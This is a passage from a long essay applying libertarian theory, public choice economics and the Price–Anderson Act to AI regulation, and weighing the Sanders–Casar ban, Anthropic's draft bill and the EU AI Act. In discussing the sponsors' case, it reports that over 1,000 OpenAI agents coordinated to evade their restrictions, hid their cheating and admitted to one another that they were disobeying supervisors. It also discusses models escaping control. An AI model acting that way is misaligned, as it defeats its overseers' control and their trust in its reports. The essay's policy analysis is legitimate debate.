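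Libertarian principles give Goldwasser considerable support. A mathematician's discovery of a flaw in a code harms nobody until someone decides to use it to steal or spy, so by Nozick's test the state may not forbid the research unless the researcher is planning a crime. The state has a better case for restricting publication, because a thief could use the details before banks had replaced their systems. Goldwasser's argument that foreigners will make the same discoveries is weaker against a ban on superintelligence, because people can repair a code once they find the flaw but cannot repair the damage after extinction.

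A request to stop research also violates no one's rights, as long as the company is free to refuse. That freedom is doubtful here. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, in what he calls something "like a secret regulatory regime", and a company can't comfortably refuse a request from a government that can block its models. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is also considering formal rules, which might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. According to Constantin, the rules could also let the agency see findings first. A minimal state could use this early access to help people repair their systems, but a spy agency might prefer to keep a weakness secret and exploit it.

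### States as killers

Anarchists think it is a mistake to ask states for protection from mass killing, because states have done most of it. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, excluding battle deaths. Governments also built the nuclear weapons that could kill hundreds of millions more, and no AI company has done anything comparable.

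A defender of the minimal state can answer that most of the deaths Rummel counted occurred under dictatorships, which were nothing like minimal states. The danger is also so large that lowering the chance of extinction by two percentage points would prevent about 166 million expected deaths, nearly as many as Rummel attributed to all governments over 88 years. But this argument fails if the state's own weapons programme adds more risk than its inspectors remove.

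Even an anarchist needn't oppose every action a state takes against AI. In *Some Further Unaddressed Points* (Cato Unbound, 2013), Huemer says he doesn't believe in political authority, the supposed special right of governments to rule. On his view, officials may do only what private people may do in the same situation. That counts against taxing people to pay for inspections. But if private guards may switch off a system that is about to kill their clients, police officers may too.

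## Why the state may fail even where rights permit it to act

A state may be entitled to stop a dangerous AI project and still do it so badly that people would be safer without its help. Similarly, you have the right to repair the brakes on your own car, but you probably shouldn't if you know nothing about brakes. Libertarians who argue from rights should care about the state's competence as much as those who argue from consequences, because a clumsy regulator also coerces people who endanger nobody, at taxpayers' expense.

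Public choice is the study of politicians, officials and voters as people who respond to their own incentives. Economists assume that a baker wants to make money, and public choice economists assume that the official who inspects her bakery also pursues his own interests. Even an inspector who isn't corrupt may want a larger budget, a quiet life or a good job when he leaves the government.

### Capture

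Suppose a new rule raises the price of AI services by $10 a year for each of 340 million Americans, and the money goes to three companies. Together they gain $3.4 billion a year, so they can afford many lobbyists to get the rule passed. Hardly any customer will spend an afternoon reading a bill to save $10. If this keeps happening, the regulator comes to serve the industry it was supposed to control, which economists call regulatory capture.

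*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is especially likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All of this is true of AI. The paper warns that companies that help write the rules can "convert public fears into private moats".

The simplest way for a safety rule to protect large companies from competition is to cost every company about the same. If a licence requires $50 million of tests and paperwork a year, a company with $80 billion in revenue can easily pay, but a start-up with $20 million can't. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) makes this point about fixed costs and gives a possible example. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cited the EU's data protection law as a template for regulating AI, and some analysts suspected that he liked it because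 smaller companies found it harder to comply with.

AIAL's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles about four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025, and counted 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. Lobbying is clearly common, but a company can lobby hard and lose, so the count doesn't measure how many laws changed as a result.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle describes joining a federal agency in 1976 to review costly regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. He was more surprised to find that companies didn't always oppose the costly rules, and that some were afraid he would get rid of them.

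His example was laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because bars compete with them. A politician can please both groups while talking only about morality.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The leading AI companies are the natural candidates for the bootleggers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, reports that Amodei wanted companies to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Economists usually suspect a cartel when rivals agree to limit what they produce. Legum also sees no real sign that Anthropic is holding back its own models.

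In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replies that researchers with nothing to gain are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed. Of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, the two who campaign about the danger have no ties to a major AI company, and the third, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

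This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but Yandle's theory applies even if the Baptists are sincere. A chief executive can believe that AI might kill everyone while his lobbyists push for whichever version of a safety law hurts his rivals most. Self-interested support for a safety law also doesn't show that its sincere supporters are wrong about the danger.

A better test is what a law would do for each group. Sunday closing laws left bootleggers in business. A ban on training more powerful models would stop the leading companies' most valuable projects, so it would be an odd thing for them to want out of self-interest, although a freeze would also protect whichever company was ahead when it began. Exempting companies that already hold a licence from new tests would be much more suspicious, because it would help them without making anyone safer.

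### The ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly because of two world wars and the Great Depression. According to Econlib, the government gave up much of its new power after each crisis, but never all of it. Higgs called this a ratchet effect. Econlib describes the same pattern in the surveillance that followed the September 11 attacks and the financial regulation that followed the 2008 crash.

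Suppose an agency with 100 inspectors hires 900 more in an emergency and keeps 300 of them afterwards. It then enters the next emergency with 400. Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, adds that some emergency laws stay in force, court decisions made during the crisis become precedents, and the public gets used to a more powerful government. He thinks this change in attitudes matters most. According to the F. A. Hayek Program, his view is that a crisis alone isn't enough to make government grow permanently, because prevailing ideas can also hold it back.

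If an AI system killed several thousand people, Congress might let officials inspect every large data centre and read what its customers were running. That power would help them find dissidents as well as it would help them find an escaped AI system. Libertarians can object that officials would keep the power even if the danger passed, and would look for new uses for it. This is a better objection than merely saying that the power would last, since the danger might last too.

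### What officials don't know

Laws aimed at the most capable AI models usually need a threshold to identify them, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many such thresholds soon became outdated. Lawmakers wrote them before "reasoning" models arrived, which gain much of their ability from an extra stage of training. The thresholds would have missed these models, although they were plainly among the most capable.

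Thresholds can also cover too much. Ball expects any given AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. If an official spends two years writing a rule for a capability that costs $100 million, the capability may cost $1 million by the time he finishes, and small firms that nobody meant to regulate may have to comply.

Even officials who know of a better rule may choose a crude one. Yandle noticed that regulators prefer simple, uniform rules because they are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. Petrochemical plants, for example, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, although a target for the whole plant would have cut pollution just as much for far less money. An AI regulator with the same incentives might require the same tests for a system that designs viruses and one that plays chess.

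How much this ignorance matters depends on the task. Officials can't tell a company how to make a superintelligence safe, because nobody knows how. They need much less expertise to check whether the company has stopped a large training run, since they can learn a good deal from its electricity meter.

### The Price–Anderson Act

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but few would without affordable insurance against a catastrophe. Congress responded with the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which limits how much the industry has to pay the public after an accident. The Act is probably the best American example of a government dealing with a small risk of an enormous disaster.

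The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out how the limit works today. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The most the public can receive is therefore

$500 million + 95 × $158 million ≈ $15.5 billion,

or about $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge. Owners needn't pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the full amount could take over six years to arrive. Beyond the limit, Congress decides whether victims get anything more and where the money comes from.

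In return, the owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, and victims can get insurance money quickly. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Some families sent back what they hadn't spent. The insurers paid about $71 million in all, and no American accident has exceeded the first layer of insurance.

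A severe nuclear accident in the United States could easily do more damage than the liability limit covers. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, leaving at least $42 billion uncovered.

The limit is a subsidy, because reactor owners don't have to insure against the damage above it. One economist argued that it wasn't a subsidy, since the government had never had to pay out. Anthony Heyes, writing for the Cato Institute (2002), answered that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed.

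The size of the subsidy is much harder to establish. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it by extrapolating from what insurers charged for the risk they covered to the risk that nobody covered. Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later corrected an error in this work, which cut the estimate to about a tenth. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* used engineers' estimates of the chance of an accident and got an even lower figure.

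| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year | Subsidy for 94 working reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, highest figure | $33 million | $3.1 billion |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | About $3.3 million | About $310 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | About $600,000 | About $56 million |

The highest estimate is 55 times the lowest, and none is very reliable. The Congressional Budget Office warned that its figure wasn't precise. It assumed that an accident costing $500 billion would happen three times in 100 million years, which comes to only $15,000 a year, and it didn't break down the rest of the $600,000. Heyes criticized his own work more strongly. Extrapolating from premiums makes sense only if somebody at the insurance company knows how likely a catastrophe is, and he wrote that "no such person exists". He described the situation as "symmetric ignorance", because the industry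 knew no more than the government. Expert witnesses in a Canadian court case about a similar law had nothing better to cite than Dubin and Rothwell's study.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is more positive about the insurers. It finds that they work hard to assess each reactor and seem to succeed in pricing the risk they bear. But they bear only the first $500 million at each site, and by law they don't have to price the catastrophe itself.

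Congress meant the law to help an infant industry for ten years. It has since renewed the law five times, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years. Companies built their plans around the protection, which gave them a reason to lobby for more of it. According to a Financial Times item in nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), Japanese lenders to a new American nuclear project still wanted assurance that they wouldn't be liable for a meltdown.

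The limit also created more work for regulators, who had to make companies prevent the worst accidents because companies that don't have to pay for them have less reason to do so. AIER (2026), a free-market institute, complains that the law's extensions have kept federal regulators in charge, and that their activism contributed to delays and cost overruns. If AIER is right, the government that shielded the industry from the full cost of catastrophes also made the rest of its work too expensive.

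A government asked to price an extreme risk from AI may avoid the question by limiting what companies owe. At $10 million a death, a $16.3 billion limit would cover about 1,600 deaths. Beyond that, a company would have no financial reason to avoid killing another million people. Congress need not repeat this mistake. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want AI companies to face civil and even criminal liability when people misuse their systems.

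### Two current critics

In September 2026 Reason published *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe*, by Matthew Petti. He argues that fear of superintelligence has led regulators and industry leaders to favour keeping AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". He thinks a ban on uncontrolled research would take "tyrannical means" to enforce, and would stop the public from learning what AI can do and from building defences against its harmful uses. His example of what safety advocates hope for is the better of two futures in the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the US government forces all the AI laboratories to merge under presidential control.

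Petti is right that safety policy can lead to secrecy. When the National Security Agency asked companies to pause work on breaking codes, the public learned of it from reporters. But a safety law can also force companies to publish their test results. Whether power becomes concentrated also depends on the policy. Merging the laboratories would leave one very powerful developer, which forbidding everyone to build a superintelligence would avoid. Petti also traces the fear to an "almost religious belief", but a belief can be true even if people hold it for strange reasons.

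In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Ball calls himself a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy and describes the state as "a kind of tragic necessity". He opposes nearly all AI regulation, including pauses and bans, and is sceptical that AI will kill everyone. Yet he wants the state to manage catastrophic risks from misuse, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants.

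He gives four reasons. Catastrophes are very bad, protecting people from them is a large part of why states exist, and companies have too little reason to prevent damage they could never pay for. The fourth reason, which he thinks may be the most important, is that the state will get involved whatever libertarians say. He fears that once security officials see what AI can do, they will try to keep it for themselves. Libertarians who deny the danger will then have no say in how far the state goes, so he wants them to propose narrow limits first.

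Ball's first three reasons apply just as well to an AI system that escapes and kills people without anyone misusing it. He leaves that danger out because he doubts it is real, but someone who gave it a 1% chance could accept his whole argument and extend it to the risk of extinction.

Under Ball's own proposal, the government would authorise several competing private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those who did would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Security officials would find it harder to take control with private bodies between the state and the companies, and competing certifiers might learn faster than a single agency. But protection from lawsuits in return for oversight is rather like the bargain in the Price–Anderson Act, and certifiers might compete by being lenient, a danger Ball acknowledges and tries to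 guard against. A voluntary scheme also can't stop a reckless developer who stays outside it.

### The same incentives predict too little safety

Public choice theory can also predict too little regulation. If a safety rule costs three companies $3.4 billion a year and makes everyone slightly safer, the companies have a strong reason to fight it, and few of the people it protects will notice. A politician running for election in 2028 gets no credit for preventing a disaster in 2040. Even among voters worried about AI, few rank it among their most important issues.

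*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts, who were mainly worried that industry influence would produce weak AI regulation, a lack of regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals. These are the fears of only 17 people, but some events fit them. On September 29, 2026, President Trump announced an AI safety accord with the heads of leading technology companies, who promised independent audits and board supervision. Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that the accord is voluntary and has no effective enforcement. The Price–Anderson Act also fits, since the nuclear industry lobbied for lower liability and got it.

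This reply weakens the case for leaving AI alone, because a state that does nothing may be doing what the companies want. But it doesn't show that the state would do better with more power. One reader of Huemer's *The Case for Tyranny* argued that politics fails just as markets do, so there is no reason to assume that a state will handle existential risk better. Huemer answered that this leaves open how to deal with dangerous individuals.

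### Police and armies

Defenders of the minimal state already trust the government with police and armies, even though police unions protect bad officers and arms companies lobby for unnecessary weapons. If bad incentives were enough to rule out an AI inspectorate, they would also rule out police and armies, a conclusion that anarchists can accept but followers of Nozick can't.

A libertarian could still object that an AI inspectorate would be worse than the police because its failures would be harder to detect. People notice when burglaries go up, and they can compare their town with the next one. But until an AI catastrophe happens, a useless inspectorate and an excellent one will both report that there were none. That is a real disadvantage, but an army that deters invasion has it too. Libertarians who accept the army therefore have reason to give the inspectors a narrow task and check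 their work, rather than reject an inspectorate altogether.

### When failure is permanent

A failed regulator also does less damage than extinction. Suppose an AI inspectorate costs the economy $500 billion a year for 50 years, or $25 trillion in all. If we again count a death as a loss of $10 million, the inspectorate would still be worth having if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 0.03 percentage points. People could also abolish it if it proved useless.

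But this assumes that the inspectorate lowers the risk. If it approves dangerous projects to please the companies, it may increase the risk by reassuring people who would otherwise have objected. Some government failures might also be irreversible. A government with sole control of a superintelligence might never have to face an election or a rebellion again. A permanent tyranny could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

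Suppose that several companies racing one another carry a 2% chance of killing everyone, and that merging them under one government would lower this to 1% but add a 3% chance of permanent tyranny. The merger is then worthwhile only if living under that tyranny would be less than a third as bad as extinction. Nobody knows the right numbers, but a libertarian would be foolish to assume that the chance of tyranny is zero.

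This is a strong argument against a government monopoly but a much weaker one against a ban. Officials who stop everyone from building a superintelligence don't get one themselves. They do get considerable power to monitor data centres, which they could abuse, but it would be hard to rule the world with that power. The greater danger is that a government would ban private companies from building a superintelligence but exempt its own military, so a ban has to apply to the state as well.

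### Leaving less to officials

A law can answer some of these objections by giving officials fewer decisions to make. For example, it could order a company to halt a project whenever one of its systems copies itself outside the company's control, and to keep it halted until outside experts confirm a repair. With a fixed trigger like this, the company has less to gain from befriending the official in charge. Triggers based on what a system does should also stay useful longer than those based on how much computing power went into it. But a company might avoid looking for the behaviour that would set them off, so the law would also have to require monitoring.

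Expiry dates are meant to stop the ratchet, but they work only if renewal is difficult. The Price–Anderson Act has had one since 1957 and has been renewed repeatedly. Emergency search powers and limits on a company's liability should lapse unless officials produce new evidence that they are needed. An expiry date makes less sense for the basic rule against exposing people to a serious risk of death. Laws against murder don't expire, and each renewal of an AI ban would give the companies another chance to defeat it.

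The power to stop a project is probably safer with courts than with an agency. A judge hears both sides and gives reasons in public, and because she deals with many kinds of case, she is less likely than a specialist regulator to want a job in the industry. She will also know less about AI, and Ball especially dislikes letting judges and juries second-guess how companies design their algorithms. But a court doesn't have to redesign anything if it only has to decide whether a project is dangerous enough to stop. Inspectors could gather the evidence and ask for an order, as detectives ask for a warrant. In an emergency they might have to act first and justify themselves within days.

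Finally, the state should avoid selling permission to do dangerous work. If a project would expose everyone to a 1% chance of death, paying $50 million for a licence doesn't make it acceptable, and if the project is safe, the fee only keeps out poorer competitors. A general prohibition treats start-ups and large companies alike. The state could pay for any necessary inspections itself, as it does for police investigations, and spend most of the money on inspecting the few developers whose systems could do the most harm. Higgs would add that none of these limits will last through a panic unless people decide beforehand what they want their government to do in one.

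## Current AI laws and bills judged by libertarian standards

The arguments so far suggest five questions to ask about any measure that restricts AI:

1. Does it target an activity that endangers people who haven't agreed to the danger?
2. Could harm follow without anyone making a further wrong decision?
3. Who has to prove the danger, and to whom?
4. Does the state owe anyone compensation?
5. What stops the power from growing?

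A law that forbids something harmless coerces people who have wronged nobody, and careful procedure can't fix that. Other faults are easier to repair, since lawmakers can later add a right of appeal or an expiry date.

Two American proposals and one European law give very different answers.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on September 23, 2026, that would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI.

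Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the Sanders bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Building such a system without knowing how to control it is a lot like playing Russian roulette on everyone, so a follower of Nozick could support banning it. The second covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. This definition is based on ability, so a libertarian could accept it only as a rough stand-in for danger, as a speed limit is for dangerous driving.

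The ban on precursors goes much further. Del Schlangen, in Reason in November, quotes the bill's definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

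Schlangen objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, and that it would outlaw AI that leading companies have already built. The bill's sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Read literally, the bill could make it illegal for a hospital to keep a capable model that it uses only to summarise patients' notes.

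Punishing people before any harm is not enough by itself to condemn the bill, because laws against drunk driving do the same, and so would a law against Russian roulette. Schlangen's objection is much stronger against the words "could lead to". For a company's model that is good at AI research to lead to extinction, somebody would have to use it to build a superintelligence, which would then have to escape or fall into a murderer's hands. If a person still has to make the reckless decision to build the superintelligence, owning the first model is like raising an army, and by Nozick's test the state may not forbid owning it.

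The case would be different if the model designed its successor, which designed the next one, with nobody approving each step. Starting that process might be the last human decision before the harm. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that an intelligence explosion is close, but he thinks this kind of closed loop is a better target for regulation than superintelligence or computing power. He argues that people have enough chances to step in as long as AI handles separate tasks. A ban on running the loop would pass Nozick's test more easily than a ban on owning a model that might be used in one.

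Casar may be moving in that direction. He said on a podcast in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI, would be an important priority for the next Congress. But when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which Schlangen says mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

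The penalties make the definitions matter more. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Punishing recklessness is consistent with a theory that forbids reckless endangerment, but under this bill someone could be reckless about whether a model has a listed trait without being reckless about anyone's life. For example, a programmer might download a model to play poker against, strongly suspecting that it can bluff.

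### A pause with no fixed end

The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. The threshold measures a project's size, so it would stop a huge weather model as readily as a system designed to take over other people's computers.

According to Stan, the pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Officials would not have to show that a particular project was dangerous, and a developer could not get an exemption just by showing that its project was safe. If Congress created the department and then refused to pay for enough staff, the pause could last indefinitely.

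Afterwards, developers would need a charter from the department, and Roll Call reports that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. These rules put the burden of proof on developers. It is reasonable to make a man pointing a revolver at someone prove that it isn't loaded, but the state should first have to prove that he is holding a revolver, and a count of operations doesn't prove that.

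The sponsors rely heavily on the summer's break-ins to make their case. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinating to get around their restrictions, and criticizes OpenAI for taking nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. But the break-ins are a better argument for restricting the use of badly contained agents than for banning possession of models.

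The sponsors also point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if it became too dangerous, and say that none has taken meaningful steps to back up its promise. A libertarian court might not enforce these promises, because a public announcement isn't a contract, but it could still use them as evidence. A company that knowingly went past the point where it had said it would stop would struggle to deny that it understood the danger.

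Casar complained that AI is less regulated than the average food truck. Many libertarians would reply that food trucks are regulated too much, rather than AI too little.

Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, offers no compensation to anyone. Under Nozick's principle, only users who lose an essential tool would have a strong complaint about this. The summary also proposes a "corporate death penalty" for companies. If this meant closing a company's safe businesses along with its dangerous project, it would go well beyond self-defence.

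The ban can be permanent if it covers only projects that seriously endanger people, but the new department's power to monitor advanced systems throughout their life cycle is harder to keep narrow. The ban should also explicitly cover the military, because American courts usually presume that "person" in a law doesn't include the government.

### Anthropic's draft and the meaning of "imminent"

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, would give the government far less power. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The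 Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

This sounds like Rothbard's demand for an immediate threat, but a risk can be imminent when the harm isn't. Suppose a company plans to release a model tomorrow, and the model has a 1% chance of killing everyone at some point in the next three years. People will be exposed to the danger tomorrow, but any deaths may be years away. The judge can block the release if she thinks only the exposure has to be imminent, but not if she thinks the deaths do. If she lets the release go ahead and the system is deceptive, she might not get another chance to stop it.

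Rothbard would accept only the second reading, since he wanted proof of an attack rather than of a danger, but that reading makes the draft nearly useless for preventing extinction. Even on the first reading, a judge would have to decide whether a 1% chance is high enough.

The minimum of 50 victims is also odd under a theory of rights. Killing 40 people would violate the same right 40 times, but Commerce couldn't get an order against a model that was about to do so unless it also threatened enough injuries or damage. The draft also allows more than Nozick might, because it treats the danger of a terrorist using a model to make a bioweapon the same way as the danger of a model escaping, even though the first depends on a further wrong decision by the terrorist.

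### Too weak for safety advocates

Critics of Anthropic's draft bill compare it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's version makes it much harder to stop a dangerous model. A judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or independent evaluators, and would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

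Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. A judge who has found an imminent risk to more than 50 people has arguably already considered that harm, but the finding would be the same for 51 deaths as for 8.3 billion, and that difference should matter to anyone weighing harms.

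The evaluators are another weakness. They would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and the companies they examined could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Competition usually rewards sellers who please their customers, and the customers here are the AI companies rather than the people those companies might kill. Evaluators would also have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, which may be too long to prevent the harm.

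Libertarians may object most to the draft's restriction on everyone except the Commerce Department. Hashim reports that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks it would probably make such court orders harder to get than they are now. A woman living next to a dangerous laboratory might have to rely on officials in Washington to defend her, even if they owed the company a favour. Someone who believes in an individual right of self-defence should want her to be able to go to court herself.

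An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The company has since admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the bill to protect itself after the executive branch targeted it. Protection from such targeting is a good reason to require a court, even if Anthropic's motive may be self-interested, because officials can otherwise pressure a company privately, as they may have done over cryptography research, without anyone having to give reasons in public.

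Hashim also complains that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Libertarians who fear that state power ratchets up may see this as the draft's best feature. I think they should keep the independent judge but change what Commerce has to prove. The judge could block a model if Commerce showed that it posed a serious risk of mass death and that waiting would probably remove the last chance to prevent the deaths, even if they were years away.

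### Europe's power over the market

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, require the provider to reduce serious risks, and restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

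The Act uses the same threshold as the American pause, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but places a lighter burden on developers who cross it. The Commission presumes that a model above the threshold carries "systemic risk", and the model's provider must then assess and reduce that risk. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. If the presumption is wrong, an honest developer loses time and money on tests but doesn't have to stop its project.

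Systemic risk includes threats to public health and safety, but also harm to society as a whole, which might cover a model that lowers the quality of political debate. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission can fine them if they don't. A follower of Nozick would want to separate these duties from those that prevent killing.

A more serious problem is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Controlling sales makes sense if the main danger is that customers will misuse a model, but if a system might escape during testing, the Commission could act too late. Withdrawing a model from the European market would not protect people in Lyon from a copy that had already escaped from a laboratory in Texas. The Commission therefore has more power over misuse than over escapes, even though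 Nozick's case for force is stronger for escapes, since harm from misuse usually requires a further wrong decision by someone outside the company.

The Commission can also investigate a company, decide from its own evidence that the company broke the rules, and fine it. The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval beforehand, which would better protect an innocent developer.

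The maximum fine is €2.4 billion for a company with a turnover of €80 billion. For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, it is €15 million, or nine months of sales, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. The fines don't compensate the people a dangerous model has put at risk. They are also a poor response to a serious risk of extinction, because a company that expects to earn much more than the fine may treat it as a business expense. The power to withdraw a model matters more, though it applies only in Europe.

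The Commission can change the computing threshold without a new Act, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. That helps the Commission keep up with better training methods, but it also lets the Commission's power grow more easily than the Commerce Department's would under Anthropic's draft.

### The results

| Question | Superintelligence bill | Anthropic's draft | EU powers |
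|---|---|---|---|
| Does it target danger to people who haven't agreed? | The core ban mostly does; the precursor ban and pause also cover safe projects | Yes, but only above a high minimum of harm | Partly, since it also covers broader social harms |
| Could harm follow without a further wrong decision? | Yes for systems that might escape; usually not for help with weapons | Yes for escapes; usually not for bioweapons or cyberattacks | Yes for escapes, but testing before sale is exempt |
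| Who must prove the danger? | Nobody during the pause; developers then need approval | The Commerce Department, to a federal judge | The Commission decides first; companies can go to court |
| Does the state owe compensation? | Little to developers; perhaps some to users who lose essential tools | Not for blocking a dangerous model; perhaps for blocking a safe one by mistake | Not for withdrawing a dangerous model; perhaps for a mistaken withdrawal |
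| What stops the power from growing? | Very little, since the pause has no fixed end | The court, and the need for Congress to change the rules | Courts, and objections from Parliament or governments |

### One clause, several verdicts

Libertarians who agreed on these answers could still vote differently. For example, one precursor trait is the ability to help design biological weapons. A follower of Rothbard would remove it from the bill, as he would any ban on owning weapons. A follower of Nozick would probably agree if the company kept the model under control, since a murderer would still have to decide to misuse it. She might forbid the company to publish the weights, and would certainly worry if the model could escape. Mill would have considered the model's other uses. If it also helped people develop vaccines, he might have let the company sell it but required a register of customers,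 as he proposed for poisons.

Followers of Mill, Rothbard and Nozick would divide differently over the clause in Anthropic's draft about the harm of blocking a model. Suppose a new model has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive, or 8.3 million expected deaths, and blocking it would delay a medicine and lead to 10 million deaths. A follower of Mill who compared only the deaths would allow the release. A follower of Rothbard would also allow it, but he would ignore the medicine and argue that nobody had proved an attack. A follower of Nozick would have the most reason to block it, because the people at risk haven't agreed to the risk, however many patients need the medicine.

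They would also disagree about the European Commission's power to inspect a model before anyone has shown that it is dangerous. Mill would probably have accepted inspections that cost little, as a precaution against accidents. A follower of Nozick might first want evidence about the particular company, unless she accepted an exception for catastrophe like the one for the 500 warehouses. A follower of Rothbard would say that an inspector who forces his way into an innocent company's computers is trespassing and should compensate the company himself.
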